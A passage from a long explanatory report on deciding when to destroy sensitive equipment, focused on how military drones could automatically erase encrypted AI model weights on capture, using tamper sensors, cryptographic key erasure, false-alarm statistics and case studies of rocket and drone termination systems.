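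Veeravalli and Banerjee also simulated Shiryaev's rule. When they allowed a 12 percent chance of a false alarm, the rule took about 7 observations on average to detect a change. Reducing that chance to 0.56 percent raised the delay to 14 observations, and reducing it to 0.00056 percent raised it to 28. Each tenfold cut in false alarms added four or five observations to the delay. This is a short wait for a device that takes many readings a second and erases itself quickly, but a crew that needs an hour to smash its equipment may not have time for even one more reading.

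Waiting for a single unmistakable event is less efficient. It resembles the Shewhart chart, an early factory quality-control method that considers only the latest measurement. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that ignoring past measurements discards information, and that Page's method performs much better when the change is small. Bucher's decision to wait for gunfire had the same weakness, because it gave too little weight to the earlier signs taken together.

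Shiryaev's and Page's rules both penalize every step of delay, so neither fits emergency destruction exactly. For a crew, delay does little harm until the time margin runs out and a great deal afterwards. Frazier and Yu's moving limits are closer to what a crew needs.

### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure well. The United States has records of many harmless encounters at sea and in the air, so it could estimate how often a given warning sign appears when no seizure follows. But it has records of very few seizures, so any estimate of how often the same sign precedes one is mostly a guess.

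A rough guess at the ratio of harms may still be enough. If a missed capture is between 5 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the basic threshold lies between 1 and 17 percent. A crew that puts p at 40 percent should therefore start destruction wherever the ratio falls in that range, provided it can still finish in time. The formula gives little help when p is between 1 and 17 percent.

If the crew can't say how likely a change is at any particular time, it can prepare for the worst timing. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that among rules with equally rare false alarms, no single rule gives the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore proposed choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case delay. Page's method is exactly optimal by this standard, but the observer must know what the readings look like before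 and after the change.

L and M also have no obvious common unit. M might be a wrecked radio and a cancelled patrol, while L might be years of lost intelligence. But the threshold depends only on their ratio. A commander can judge before the mission how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed capture, and an answer of N gives a threshold of 1/(N + 1). Doctors make similar judgements without a formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) notes that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. Someone should settle these weights in advance, because a captain under fire may overweight the most visible loss.

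Every term can involve lives. Destroying a pilot's checklists can endanger the crew even if nobody captures the aircraft, and people can die destroying equipment under fire whether or not they keep the secrets safe. One solution is to put a price on these harms. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a study led by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson in which the value of a forecast included the costs of injuries, evacuations and lost public trust. Another is to rule out some actions before anyone compares losses, as military plans do when they put the safety of staff first. This is easier to follow in an emergency, but it accounts only for the lives of people nearby. A captured code could also get people killed elsewhere, and L should include those deaths.

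The hardest assumption to defend is that the evidence doesn't depend on the crew's rule. A hurricane doesn't change course because officials have chosen a threshold, but an adversary who knows the trigger can avoid it. Suppose that in the lookout example, a ship planning a seizure behaves exactly like one that is only harassing. Every reading then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the crew no information. Shiryaev's probability still rises by about 1 percentage point per interval, because harassment may have turned into a planned seizure, and it passes the 5 percent threshold after 25 minutes. The rule then depends only on elapsed time. Lorden's method, which plans for the worst timing, doesn't solve this problem because it still assumes that the readings change when the threat does.

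Frequent faked attacks also weaken the evidence, because they make alarming behaviour more common in harmless encounters and so push the likelihood ratio towards 1. A crew that responds by raising its threshold becomes easier to surprise.

The best defence is to rely on signs that the adversary can't avoid in a real capture and would find hard to fake. Boarders have to come alongside, and a thief usually has to open a device or connect to it before copying its memory. These signs come very late, so they are useful triggers only when destruction is fast.

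## What can trigger automatic erasure of an AI model, and how does it work?

Cryptographic erasure destroys only the key to the model's encrypted weights, so it can be fast enough for a device to wait for late signs of capture, such as someone opening the case.

### One device, step by step

Consider an imaginary drone that carries a 4-gigabyte model.

1. Before the mission, the owner encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte key made for this drone alone, and keeps another copy of the model at the depot.
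2. The owner loads the key into a security chip, a separate circuit with its own protected memory, sensors and small battery. The drone's main computer cannot read the key out of it.
3. When the drone starts up, the chip uses the key to decrypt the weights into the main computer's working memory, where the model runs.
4. A sensor reading passes its limit, for example because someone has lifted the lid.
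5. The chip overwrites the key.
6. The main computer stops the model and overwrites the working memory.
7. If there is still power, the device also overwrites the encrypted file.

The security chip erases the key without the main computer's help, because that computer may have crashed or may already be under the captor's control. The chip erases the key first because doing so prevents a lot of harm in very little time, which is also why keys head the Navy's destruction lists.

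Giving each drone its own key also prevents a captor from combining what survives in different wrecks. If a whole fleet shared one key, the captor could take it from one drone and use it to decrypt the file from another, or a better model that the owner installed later.

### Erasing a key and overwriting a file

The model file is 125 million times as long as the key. The table compares the three jobs, assuming that the drone can write 500 megabytes a second to storage and 50 gigabytes a second to working memory. These speeds vary widely among real devices.

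| | Erase the key | Overwrite the stored file | Overwrite the working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 32 bytes | 4 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Time needed | A few thousandths of a second at most | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| If power fails halfway | Probably too late to matter | Half the weights survive | Some weights may survive briefly |

A drone that has just hit the ground may not have enough power left for an eight-second overwrite, even though that would have seemed very fast to the crew of Pueblo. A cheap memory card could take ten times as long. Overwriting may also be incomplete, because flash storage spreads wear by writing new data to fresh cells, which can leave old data where ordinary software cannot reach it.

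After cryptographic erasure, the captor still has the encrypted file. A 32-byte key has about 10^77 possible values, so trying them all is hopeless. But the captor can keep the file for decades and read the model if someone finds a flaw in the cipher, so the drone should then overwrite the file if it can.

Erasing the key works only if the owner encrypted the weights before first storing them on the device and no copy of the key survives where the captor can get it. A spare key at the depot lets the owner restore a drone after a false alarm, but a spy there could sell the key, as the Walker ring sold the Navy's keys.

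NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) is the main American guidance on erasing stored data. The current edition, Revision 2, replaced the 2014 one in September 2025. Cryptographic erasure is the only technique it still covers in detail (NIST, 2025). For other techniques, it refers organisations to an industry standard, NSA specifications or a standard of their own choosing. It also covers more types of key than the 2014 edition, adds guidance on destroying keys by zeroization, and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages.

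This guidance helps in choosing how a drone should erase its model, but not when. It covers disposing of or reusing storage media, which an organisation can do without time pressure and check afterwards. In its public draft of July 2025, NIST defined the goal as making the data infeasible to access "for a given level of effort". The owner of a captured drone has to assume that a government laboratory will try to recover the data.

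### The copy that is running

A processor needs decrypted weights to run a model at a useful speed. A drone running a model therefore holds two copies of the weights, an encrypted one in storage and a readable one in working memory. Erasing the storage key does not affect the readable copy. On many devices, that copy sits in memory chips outside the processor, the exposure the TT-SEAL paper warned about.

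Step 6 erases this copy, but it is less dependable than step 5 because the main computer, or at least its memory controller, must still work after whatever set off the sensor. Cutting the power helps, because ordinary working memory loses its contents without it. But the contents take a moment to fade, so a designer shouldn't rely on that alone.

Encrypting the working memory is a stronger solution. The processor makes a new key each time it starts, keeps it on the chip, and decrypts the weights in small pieces as it needs them. Erasing this key and the key to the stored weights then makes both copies unreadable in a fraction of a second. The extra processing can slow the model down or use more power, and a small drone has little computing capacity or power to spare.

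Startup is another weak point if the security chip decrypts the model whenever someone switches the drone on, because it will do so for a captor too. The captor may not get the weights as a file, but would have a working model to experiment with. The ground crew could prevent this by loading the key just before launch, much as crews load keying material into cipher machines. A drone captured in its crate would then have no key to erase.

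A one-way drone could erase its storage key in flight, as soon as the weights are in working memory, because it needs the key only once. This would be a form of precautionary destruction. If the computer restarted in mid-air, however, it could not load the model again.

### What the sensors detect

Most tamper sensors detect someone getting into the case. The simplest is a switch under the lid. Tamper foil, a sheet of fine electrical tracks wrapped around the electronics, covers more of the device. Cutting or piercing the foil breaks a track or connects two that should be separate, and either change can trigger the erasure.

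Other sensors measure temperature and supply voltage. A chip works reliably only within certain limits of each, and outside them it may make errors that weaken its protection. A fire could push the chip past those limits, or someone could do so deliberately.

The current US government standard for such hardware is FIPS 140-3, which covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data with them. It has four security levels. For physical protection, Level 2 mainly adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the module. These help an owner who gets the module back, but the captor of a drone has no reason to avoid leaving marks.

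The chipmaker AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a Level 3 or Level 4 module that detects tampering should immediately zeroize all its unprotected security parameters, meaning unencrypted keys and similar secrets. At Level 4, the detection has to cover the entire enclosure. A Level 3 module can either have circuits that respond to abnormal temperature and voltage or pass tests showing that such conditions don't compromise it. A Level 4 module must have the circuits, as well as protection against deliberately caused errors.

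Level 4 suits a captured drone better, because the captor can take it to a laboratory and study it for as long as they like. But the standard is about keys, so it would cover the drone's 32-byte key but normally not the decrypted model in the main computer's memory. A drone with a certified security chip could therefore still contain a readable model.

Hardware security modules, which are hardened computers that hold keys for banks and other organisations, are commercial examples of this protection. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes the company's CSe-Series, which uses tamper foil to erase sensitive data when it detects mechanical, chemical or other physical intrusion. This is the maker's own account, written while the product was still going through Level 4 validation.

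A hardware security module usually sits in a data centre, where the temperature and power supply are steady and it is unlikely to be dropped. A drone flies through cold air, its battery voltage dips when the motors work hard, and it may land roughly. Its designers would need to allow a wider range of temperature, voltage and shock to avoid constant false alarms, which would make deliberate tampering harder to detect.

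### Detecting tampering and detecting capture

A breach sensor detects tampering, which usually happens only after the enemy has the drone. Other triggers can start erasure sooner, but most show only that the drone is in trouble. The table lists them roughly in the order they could act.

| Trigger | When it fires | Innocent event that looks the same | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator command | When the operator judges that capture is likely | The operator misreads a harmless situation | Drones out of contact, and captures the operator doesn't know about |
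| Lost radio link | After a set time without a signal | Jamming, hills or a broken antenna | Captures while the link still works |
| Wrong location | When the drone leaves its permitted area | Strong wind or a navigation error | Captures inside the permitted area |
| Expired timer | At a set time after launch | A delayed mission or a faulty clock | Captures before the time is up |
| Crash | On impact | A hard landing or rough handling | Soft landings, and impacts that break the sensor |
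| Loss of power | When the battery runs down or comes loose | A flat battery in storage | Captures in which the battery lasts |
| Abnormal temperature or voltage | During a fire or deliberate interference | Winter weather or an ageing battery | Interference within the normal range |
| Enclosure breach | When someone opens or pierces the case | A repair or crash damage | A captor who uses the drone without opening it |

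Every trigger except loss of power also fails if the security chip has no electricity when it needs to act.

A breach sensor is more informative if the device also has a reliable record of where it is. An open lid in a depot probably means that a mechanic is at work, while an open lid behind enemy lines almost certainly means capture. In a depot, the owner can also let authorised staff switch off automatic erasure before they open the lid.

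A lost radio link is poor evidence of capture wherever jamming is common, because many drones lose contact without being captured. In the terms of the previous section, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is useless as a trigger for a drone with no radio, such as the Molniyas found in Zaporizhzhia. Some V2U drones have a link, unlike those that CSIS described. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* cites Ukrainian intelligence on one that had a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly it.

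Location is a good trigger for a delivery truck or a reconnaissance drone that should stay on its own side, but a poor one for a one-way attack drone, which is meant to enter enemy territory. Navigation is also likely to fail when the enemy interferes with satellite signals. The same Ukrainian investigators thought that the V2U probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Such a drone could keep track of its position despite jamming, but only while its camera has a clear view.

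A timer is a promising trigger for one-way drones. Suppose a drone can stay in the air for two hours. Three hours after launch, it has either exploded or come down, and its owner has no further use for that copy of the model. Erasing it needlessly would then lose almost nothing, so erasure is justified even with hardly any evidence of capture. A timer would protect the model on a drone that failed to explode and lay unnoticed in a field overnight, but not on one that came down beside enemy soldiers after 20 minutes, which is a reason to add a crash sensor.

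### What happens when the power fails

A crash can tear out the drone's battery just when the device most needs to erase the key. Designers can deal with this by keeping the key in memory that holds data only while it has power, and giving that memory its own small battery. If that battery fails or someone removes it, the key disappears without any sensor or software having to act. However, the key will also be erased if nobody maintains the battery while the drone is in a warehouse.

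The alternative is to keep the key in permanent memory, which survives a flat battery. This suits a vehicle that may stand unused for months, but the key also survives the crash. Without power, the sensors stop working and nothing can overwrite the key, so the captor can take as long as they like to plan the next step. For equipment that an enemy is likely to collect, battery-backed memory seems the better choice if the owner can reload the key.

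### What captors have found on AI drones

Most public evidence about AI on captured weapons identifies the hardware. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counted the entries in Ukrainian Defence Intelligence's public database of foreign parts. In mid-November 2026, nine of the 6,377 component records listed Nvidia as the manufacturer. Those nine components came from several types of drone and one cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that the missile's Nvidia module "may indicate" the use of AI.

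According to DroneXL, this caution is needed because a chip on a circuit board proves only that the hardware was there, while readable code shows what the hardware was doing. The clearest example of readable code comes from the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia.

The Molniya that killed three people had no encryption, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones had none either. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, adds that some of the AI drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.

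No encryption key protected the software on these drones, so cryptographic erasure was impossible. Nvidia offers disk encryption for these modules, which suggests that the Russian developers either chose not to use it or had not yet added it. They were still testing the system, and encryption makes it harder to copy data off a drone and diagnose failures. The published accounts describe investigators reading images and code. They do not establish that anyone copied the weights and ran the model, though the lack of encryption probably made that possible.

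Evidence about Ukraine's American-made Hornet is harder to interpret. If Russia did fail to get the software from the one that Euromaidan Press described in May 2026, erasure may have worked, but it is equally possible that the software was encrypted or that the crash destroyed the memory.

Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that Russian forces have since collected and examined a large number of downed Hornets. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, quotes a defence source as saying that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months. Drones of one type usually carry much the same model, so a single failed erasure can be enough to lose it. Suppose erasure fails on one drone in 1,000, and each failure is independent. If the enemy recovers 1,000 drones with their memory hardware intact, the chance of at least one failure is about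 63 percent. A design fault shared by the whole fleet would be worse, because a captor who found it could exploit it on every wreck.

In December 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told the news agency TASS that his engineers had broken into the Hornet's control system, watched how it behaved in a virtual environment, and gained access to its software protocols, libraries and data (Life.ru, *Сон разума*, 2026). If this is true, at least one captured Hornet still had working software, so any protection it had did not erase everything in time.

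The claim needs better evidence than Kuzyakin's word. He builds competing drones, and he gave TASS no technical details that outsiders could check. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reported in October that he had dismissed the idea of "smart AI" aboard the Hornet and described preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition. This is compatible with his claim, since an object-recognition program can contain a trained model that never changes in flight. But access to "libraries" and "data" does not necessarily mean copying that model's weights.

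### Erasure features and requirements for AI hardware

There is no good public evidence of how automatic erasure performs on AI weapons in the field. The Molniya had no encryption, so it provides none. Militarnyi notes that the Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, does not disclose even general specifications, so outsiders can't tell whether the drone has an erasure feature, what would trigger it or how often it has worked. A manufacturer has good reason to keep its erasure trigger secret from captors.

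FIPS 140-3 covers the module that holds the key, and SP 800-88 covers stored data that an organisation wants to dispose of. Neither public standard sets a trigger for erasure when a drone comes down in enemy territory, or requires anyone to clear a running AI model from the drone's memory. The US Defense Department has a policy of protecting critical technology in its weapons against reverse engineering, but much of the detailed guidance is restricted and may already contain such requirements for AI models.

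## How often would false alarms happen, and what would they cost?

Since there are no good public figures for AI devices, the best evidence about false alarms comes from rockets and test drones. Many of these carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engine or destroys the vehicle if it might endanger people below. The system protects lives rather than secrets, but it can also trigger by mistake and ruin equipment.

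### Healthy vehicles lost by mistake

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. About four minutes into the flight, the first stage had dropped away and the second-stage engine was burning normally when the rocket disappeared from the flight safety officer's screen. The officer could no longer tell where it was heading, so the officer followed standard procedure and sent a command to shut down the engine, and the rocket did not reach orbit. Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017) puts the rocket's altitude at 224 kilometres.

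In an account published by SpaceNews, Rocket Lab blamed a device on the ground that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officers. The contractor running the device had not switched on forward error correction, a method of sending extra data so that a receiver can repair damaged messages. The position data became badly corrupted, and the safety officers ended the flight after a "data loss time out". The data from Rocket Lab's own receivers was not corrupted and showed the rocket on course. When engineers replayed the recorded signals through correctly configured equipment, the fault disappeared.

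Rocket Lab had an interest in blaming someone else's equipment, but a US Army article about the safety team that ended the flight supports its account. The article, *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* (Roberts, 2018), describes the rocket as following a "safe and nominal trajectory". The next Electron reached orbit in January 2018.

The officer was probably right to send the command, because a rocket that nobody can track might be heading for a ship or a town. But the decision depended on one stream of data when a second, working stream was available. The mistake was fairly cheap, because the rocket carried only an inert payload and Rocket Lab was planning to charge $4.9 million for a commercial flight.

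In a similar mistake in March 2026, a Japanese rocket destroyed itself with nobody involved in the decision. Space One's third Kairos rocket was 68.8 seconds past lift-off and carrying five satellites. Komiya reported for Reuters that the company had found no significant abnormalities. sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) describes the probable cause, which Space One announced in August. Static electricity had built up on the rocket and caused electrical noise on a cable inside its safety system. The noise reset some communication software, and the unit that decides whether to end the flight briefly lost contact with the unit that fires the explosives in the first stage.

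The safety system was programmed to treat this lost link as a sign that it might be unable to destroy the rocket later, so it destroyed the rocket while it still could. A crew whose time margin has reached zero faces the same choice. But the fault affected only one of the safety system's two channels, and the interruption was temporary. According to TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026), this was the third Kairos failure in a row.

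The first of those failures is harder to classify. The Space.com article *3rd time's the charm* explains that in March 2024 the rocket's termination system acted five seconds after lift-off because speed and thrust were lower than expected. If the rocket could still have flown safely, the limits on speed and thrust were too strict. This was the first Kairos to fly, so its designers had to set the limits from predictions. The designers of a new drone have the same difficulty when they decide how hard a landing must be to count as a crash.

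The closest precedent for an AI device is the loss of a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, in California on 29 March 1999. Another team was testing a termination signal more than 250 kilometres away, and the drone was flying high enough to receive it. Thompson reports in *The Pentagon Capers* that the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps so that it would spiral to the ground. It could not distinguish the other team's signal from one sent by its own team. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft had cost $45 million.

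FlightGlobal traces the signal to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force coordinated radio frequencies only within each training area, and Nellis was in a different area from the drone. The manufacturer's programme manager, quoted by Norris, also blamed frequency management. The drone came down inside an American test range, and the erasure worked as designed.

In November 2001 an American target missile was lost in a similar way. It was flying normally when its termination system destroyed it 55 seconds after launch, while operators were handing control of the system from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft (NASA, *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile*, 2001).

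Apart from the first Kairos, all of these false alarms began with a communications fault. No sensor misclassified a safe flight path as dangerous. To reduce false alarms, designers should test the wiring, radio links and handovers around a sensor as carefully as the sensor itself. These cases can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, though, because they leave out the flights on which a termination system correctly did nothing.

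### Security modules that erase their keys

Hardware security modules are a closer match because they exist to protect secrets. Their makers publish the conditions that count as tampering, and several are ordinary faults. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage, sensor failure and, on one model, a low battery. Any of these makes the module erase all its unprotected secrets and stop working normally.

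Maintenance can also set off the protection. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* warns that if someone replaces the fans with the mains power off, the new fan tray must go in within an hour to avoid a tamper event. On one Thales product, opening the panel that holds the fans is itself a tamper event, so Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* encourages owners to clean the dust filter but discourages them from replacing the fans.

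Treating a failed sensor or a dying battery as an attack is reasonable, because a module that can no longer detect an intruder may not get another chance to erase its keys. But every part added for protection can then cause a false alarm if it fails.

Thales reduces this problem by varying the response. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, slightly abnormal temperature or voltage only produces a warning, which clears when conditions return to normal. A more serious fault halts the module, and the owner chooses in advance whether to decommission it as well, which makes its stored keys unusable. Removing the battery or letting it run flat always decommissions the module.

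These descriptions cover what the modules are designed to do, but not how often they have done it. Even a measured failure rate for security modules would probably underestimate the rate for a drone, which faces rougher conditions.

### A fleet of 1,000 devices

Suppose an army has 1,000 devices that carry an AI model, and each operates for 500 hours a year, for a total of 500,000 hours. If each device has one false alarm per 10,000 hours on average, the fleet has 50 needless erasures a year.

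Suppose also that the enemy captures five devices a year and the trigger detects 99 percent of captures. The trigger then correctly erases 4.95 devices a year on average. False alarms account for 50 of the roughly 55 erasures each year, or about nine in ten.

This happens even though each device seems very reliable. A device used for 500 hours a year would have one false alarm in 20 years, and the chance of one during a two-hour mission is only 0.02 percent. Most erasures are false alarms because captures are so rare. If the enemy captured 500 devices a year instead of five, and the army replaced them so that total operating hours stayed the same, only about one erasure in 11 would be needless. A trigger that looks badly designed in peacetime could therefore look excellent in a war.

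By the threshold formula, erasing on this trigger is worthwhile if a missed capture is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The trigger can therefore be worth using even if a high share of its alarms are false. The next table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate.

| One false alarm per | Needless erasures a year | Share of erasures that are needless | How many times worse a missed capture must be |
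|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 500 | 99% | 101 |
| 10,000 hours | 50 | 91% | 10 |
| 100,000 hours | 5 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.5 | 9% | 0.1 |

Proving that a device belongs in the bottom row would be hard. To be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate is no higher than one per 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, which the whole fleet would accumulate in about three weeks. For a rate of one per million hours, they need about 3 million hours, or six years of the fleet's operation.

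The calculation also leaves out storage. A sensor with its own battery runs all year, including when the device is switched off, and not only during the 500 hours of use. If false alarms were equally likely at any time, the fleet would have 876 a year, more than 800 of them while the devices were switched off. Most of those would be cheap to fix because the devices would be in a depot.

### Requiring two sensors to agree

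Requiring two sensors to detect tampering before the device erases anything can reduce false alarms. Suppose each sensor gives one false reading per 10,000 hours, and the device erases the model only if both report tampering within the same hour. If the faults are independent, the whole fleet would have a false alarm about once in 100 years.

The device also misses more captures, because it now keeps the model if either sensor fails to detect one. If each sensor independently detects 99 percent of captures, both sensors detect about 98 percent. The fleet then misses one capture every 10 years instead of one every 20.

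But faults are rarely independent. A hard landing can jolt a lid switch and crack the tamper foil at the same moment, and cold weather affects both batteries and temperature readings. If a tenth of each sensor's false readings have a cause that affects both sensors, the fleet would have about five needless erasures a year, even if the sensors almost never give false readings together by chance.

| Rule for erasing | Needless erasures a year | Missed captures |
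|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 50 | One in 20 years |
| Either of two sensors | 100 | One in 2,000 years |
| Both sensors, with independent faults | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| Both sensors, with a tenth of faults shared | 5 | One in 10 years |

The two sensors should therefore measure different things and share as little wiring and power as possible. A lid switch and a record of the device's location would be a better pair than two lid switches, because a bump that opens the lid could trigger both switches but wouldn't change the recorded location to enemy territory.

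The Kairos rocket resembled the "either" row, since a fault in one of its two channels was enough to destroy it. The Electron rocket would probably have reached orbit if the procedure had required both the contractor's data and Rocket Lab's own data to fail before anyone ended the flight.

Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. The delay matters little if the captor needs several minutes to reach the memory after opening the lid, but a captor who cuts the power between the first reading and the second could prevent the erasure.

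### What one false alarm costs

The most immediate loss is the mission. A reconnaissance drone that erases its model can no longer recognise what it sees, so the flight is wasted even if the drone comes home. A safe fallback, meaning a simpler way of controlling the vehicle without the model, usually won't save the mission, though it may save part of it. *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that the termination system on Rocket Lab's Electron rocket shut down the engine without blowing the rocket up. The rest of the rocket kept working, and Rocket Lab could test its other systems.

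Losing the model while the vehicle is moving can do far more harm, depending mostly on whether there is a fallback program. With a basic one, a truck could brake to a stop and a small drone could hover and land. Without it, the truck might leave the road and the drone might fall on someone. Even stopping can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or under fire. The EP-3 crew faced a milder loss in flight when they lost their emergency checklists, because Osborn could still fly from memory.

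Suppose a lost mission costs $1,000, a vehicle costs $100,000, and a vehicle without a fallback always crashes when its model is erased. The fleet's 50 false alarms would cost about $5 million a year without a fallback and $50,000 with a perfect one. Erasure would be worthwhile only if each capture did more than about $1 million of harm without a fallback, or about $10,000 with a perfect one. A fallback can therefore make erasure worthwhile for a model whose capture would do too little harm to justify the crashes.

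Designers can also delay part of the erasure. A moving vehicle that gets a weak warning could erase the key to its stored model but keep the running copy in working memory until the vehicle stops. If the warning is false, the vehicle finishes its journey and needs a new key afterwards. But a captor who seizes the vehicle while it is still running might reach the copy in memory.

The third consequence of a false alarm is the time and access needed to reload the model. The fallback doesn't reduce this work, but it makes it more likely that there is still a vehicle to reload. Reloading might take a few minutes in a depot, but it could take days at a remote post because someone has to bring a key and prove that they are authorised to use it. Even a security module in a data centre may need a particular person to reset it. According to Thales' *Tamper Events* page for its SafeNet Luna modules,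 by default a security officer has to clear the tamper condition before the module can return to normal.

Keeping spare keys near the front would make recovery from a false alarm faster, but the enemy might capture those too. The capture of Pueblo's surplus key cards shows how damaging that can be. A unit that expects few false alarms can keep its spare keys further back, so a more reliable sensor also makes the keys safer.

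False alarms are more dangerous when many happen at once, which an annual average doesn't show. A depot can handle fifty erasures spread over a year, or about one a week. But if a cold night erased 300 devices before an attack, it would be a military disaster, even if there were no more false alarms for the next six years and the average stayed at 50 a year. Space One seems to have recognised that a fault can spread in this way, because it plans to apply its protections against static electricity to other electrical equipment on the rocket.

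Operators who distrust the protection may switch it off. If they disabled it on a fifth of the fleet, the enemy would capture about one intact model a year instead of one every 20 years. That is ten times as many missed captures as under the two-sensor rule. Accepting slightly worse detection to reduce false alarms could therefore protect more models. A safe fallback also helps, since a crew is more likely to tolerate a feature that occasionally ruins a mission than one that might crash their vehicle.

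Nobody seems to have measured how many operators would do this, but Thales' optional setting suggests that some owners of security modules prefer to keep their keys after a temperature or voltage fault. The setting is safer than letting operators disable the whole system, because the other triggers still work.

### False alarms caused on purpose

The fleet calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but an enemy may want to cause them. An enemy who hopes to copy the model has no reason to trigger the erasure, but one who only wants to stop the drone may be as happy to make it erase the model as to shoot it down.

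A lost radio link is the easiest trigger to abuse. If 40 drones are flying in one area and each erases its model after ten minutes without a signal, an enemy can disable all 40 by jamming the area for ten minutes. That is nearly as many as the whole fleet loses to accidental false alarms in a year. The jammer doesn't need to find the drones or know how they work. The trigger also defeats much of the purpose of carrying the model aboard, which is to keep working despite jamming.

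A longer delay before erasure gives drones time to fly out of the jammed area, but it also gives a real captor more time. A drone could also head home when it loses contact.

Jamming can block an operator's command to erase but can't produce a valid one, so it would leave a captured model intact rather than cause a false alarm. However, an enemy who can imitate the command could erase the models on a whole fleet. The Global Hawk accident showed that a drone may obey a signal from the wrong transmitter even when nobody intends harm.

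That accident and the loss of the target missile led to a programme to encrypt termination commands. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes a demonstration in which the new system terminated an air-to-air missile. The signals most commonly used before then had some security but no encryption. For an AI device, the erase command should also work only once and only on one device, or an enemy could record it and retransmit it to other devices.

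An enemy would have to do more to set off other triggers. It could send false satellite navigation signals so that a drone calculates a position outside its permitted area. A strong enough radio pulse might cause the kind of electrical noise that reset the software on Kairos, although that noise came from static that had built up on the rocket's own body. An enemy could also set off a crash sensor by shooting at the drone, but by then the drone is probably lost anyway.

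A trigger is a bad one if an enemy can set it off much more easily than they can capture or destroy the device. Jamming a link is much easier, so link loss is a bad trigger on its own. Opening the case normally requires the enemy to have the device already, so a false alarm from a breach sensor gives them almost nothing extra. The exception is a device that people can reach without capturing it, such as a parked truck or a roadside sensor, because a saboteur with a screwdriver could disable these one at a time.

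Requiring two signs to agree helps less against an opponent than against accidents. Suppose a drone erases its model when it has lost its link and its crash sensor has fired. An opponent can cause the first sign at any time by jamming the link, so erasure then depends on the crash sensor alone. With the figures above, a fleet that always flew under jamming would again have 50 needless erasures a year from ordinary sensor faults. To keep the benefit of the second sign, the designer has to choose two that are both hard to cause from a distance, such as an opened case and a long period without movement outside a depot.

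An enemy could also cause false alarms until operators switch off the protection, then capture a device. A separate switch for each trigger would limit this risk. Operators under constant jamming could turn off the trigger that erases the model when the link is lost but leave the breach sensor on, since the enemy would still have to open the case to get at the model.

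## Should a person, a machine or neither decide?

A person can recognise a false alarm that would fool a sensor, but a sensor can trigger destruction when nobody is there to decide. American cipher designers long ago took a third view, that equipment should do little harm in enemy hands even if nobody destroys it in time.

### The case for a person

A person can often tell whether an event has a harmless or a hostile cause. A sensor that detects someone lifting a drone can't distinguish a farmer clearing a field from an enemy engineer, and it can't detect that a ceasefire began an hour ago. A person can also ask questions, send someone to look, or destroy some items and keep others.

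But people hesitate, and in an emergency they have other things to do. Bucher waited for gunfire before ordering destruction, and Osborn was busy flying a crippled aircraft. A commander may also put off destruction because it feels like admitting that the ship or aircraft is lost.

With a drone, the larger problem is that the operator is somewhere else. The jamming or damage that brings a drone down often also cuts its link, so the operator is most likely to lose contact just when a decision is needed. If an operator always judged correctly but had a working link in only 40 percent of captures, the enemy would get three intact models a year from the fleet in the earlier example, which loses five devices a year. A single breach sensor would reduce that to one every 20 years.

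### The case for a machine

A machine can respond in a few thousandths of a second, even under fire. Its owner can also test it thousands of times before a mission, which is not possible with a captain.

The machine carries out a decision its designers made months earlier, when they chose the sensors and set the limits. They had time to think and were not under threat, but they knew nothing about the particular field, patrol or ceasefire.

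An enemy can exploit a fixed rule. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker who can set off a tamper alarm might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. They add that disabling a working drone can do as much harm as an attack.

A more capable machine might judge intent better. For example, a drone could use its camera and its own AI model to look for approaching soldiers. But someone who extracts the model from one device can use it to design images that fool it, and Oesch and colleagues note that such images often fool other models trained for the same task. After capturing one drone, an enemy could therefore learn how to approach the rest unnoticed.

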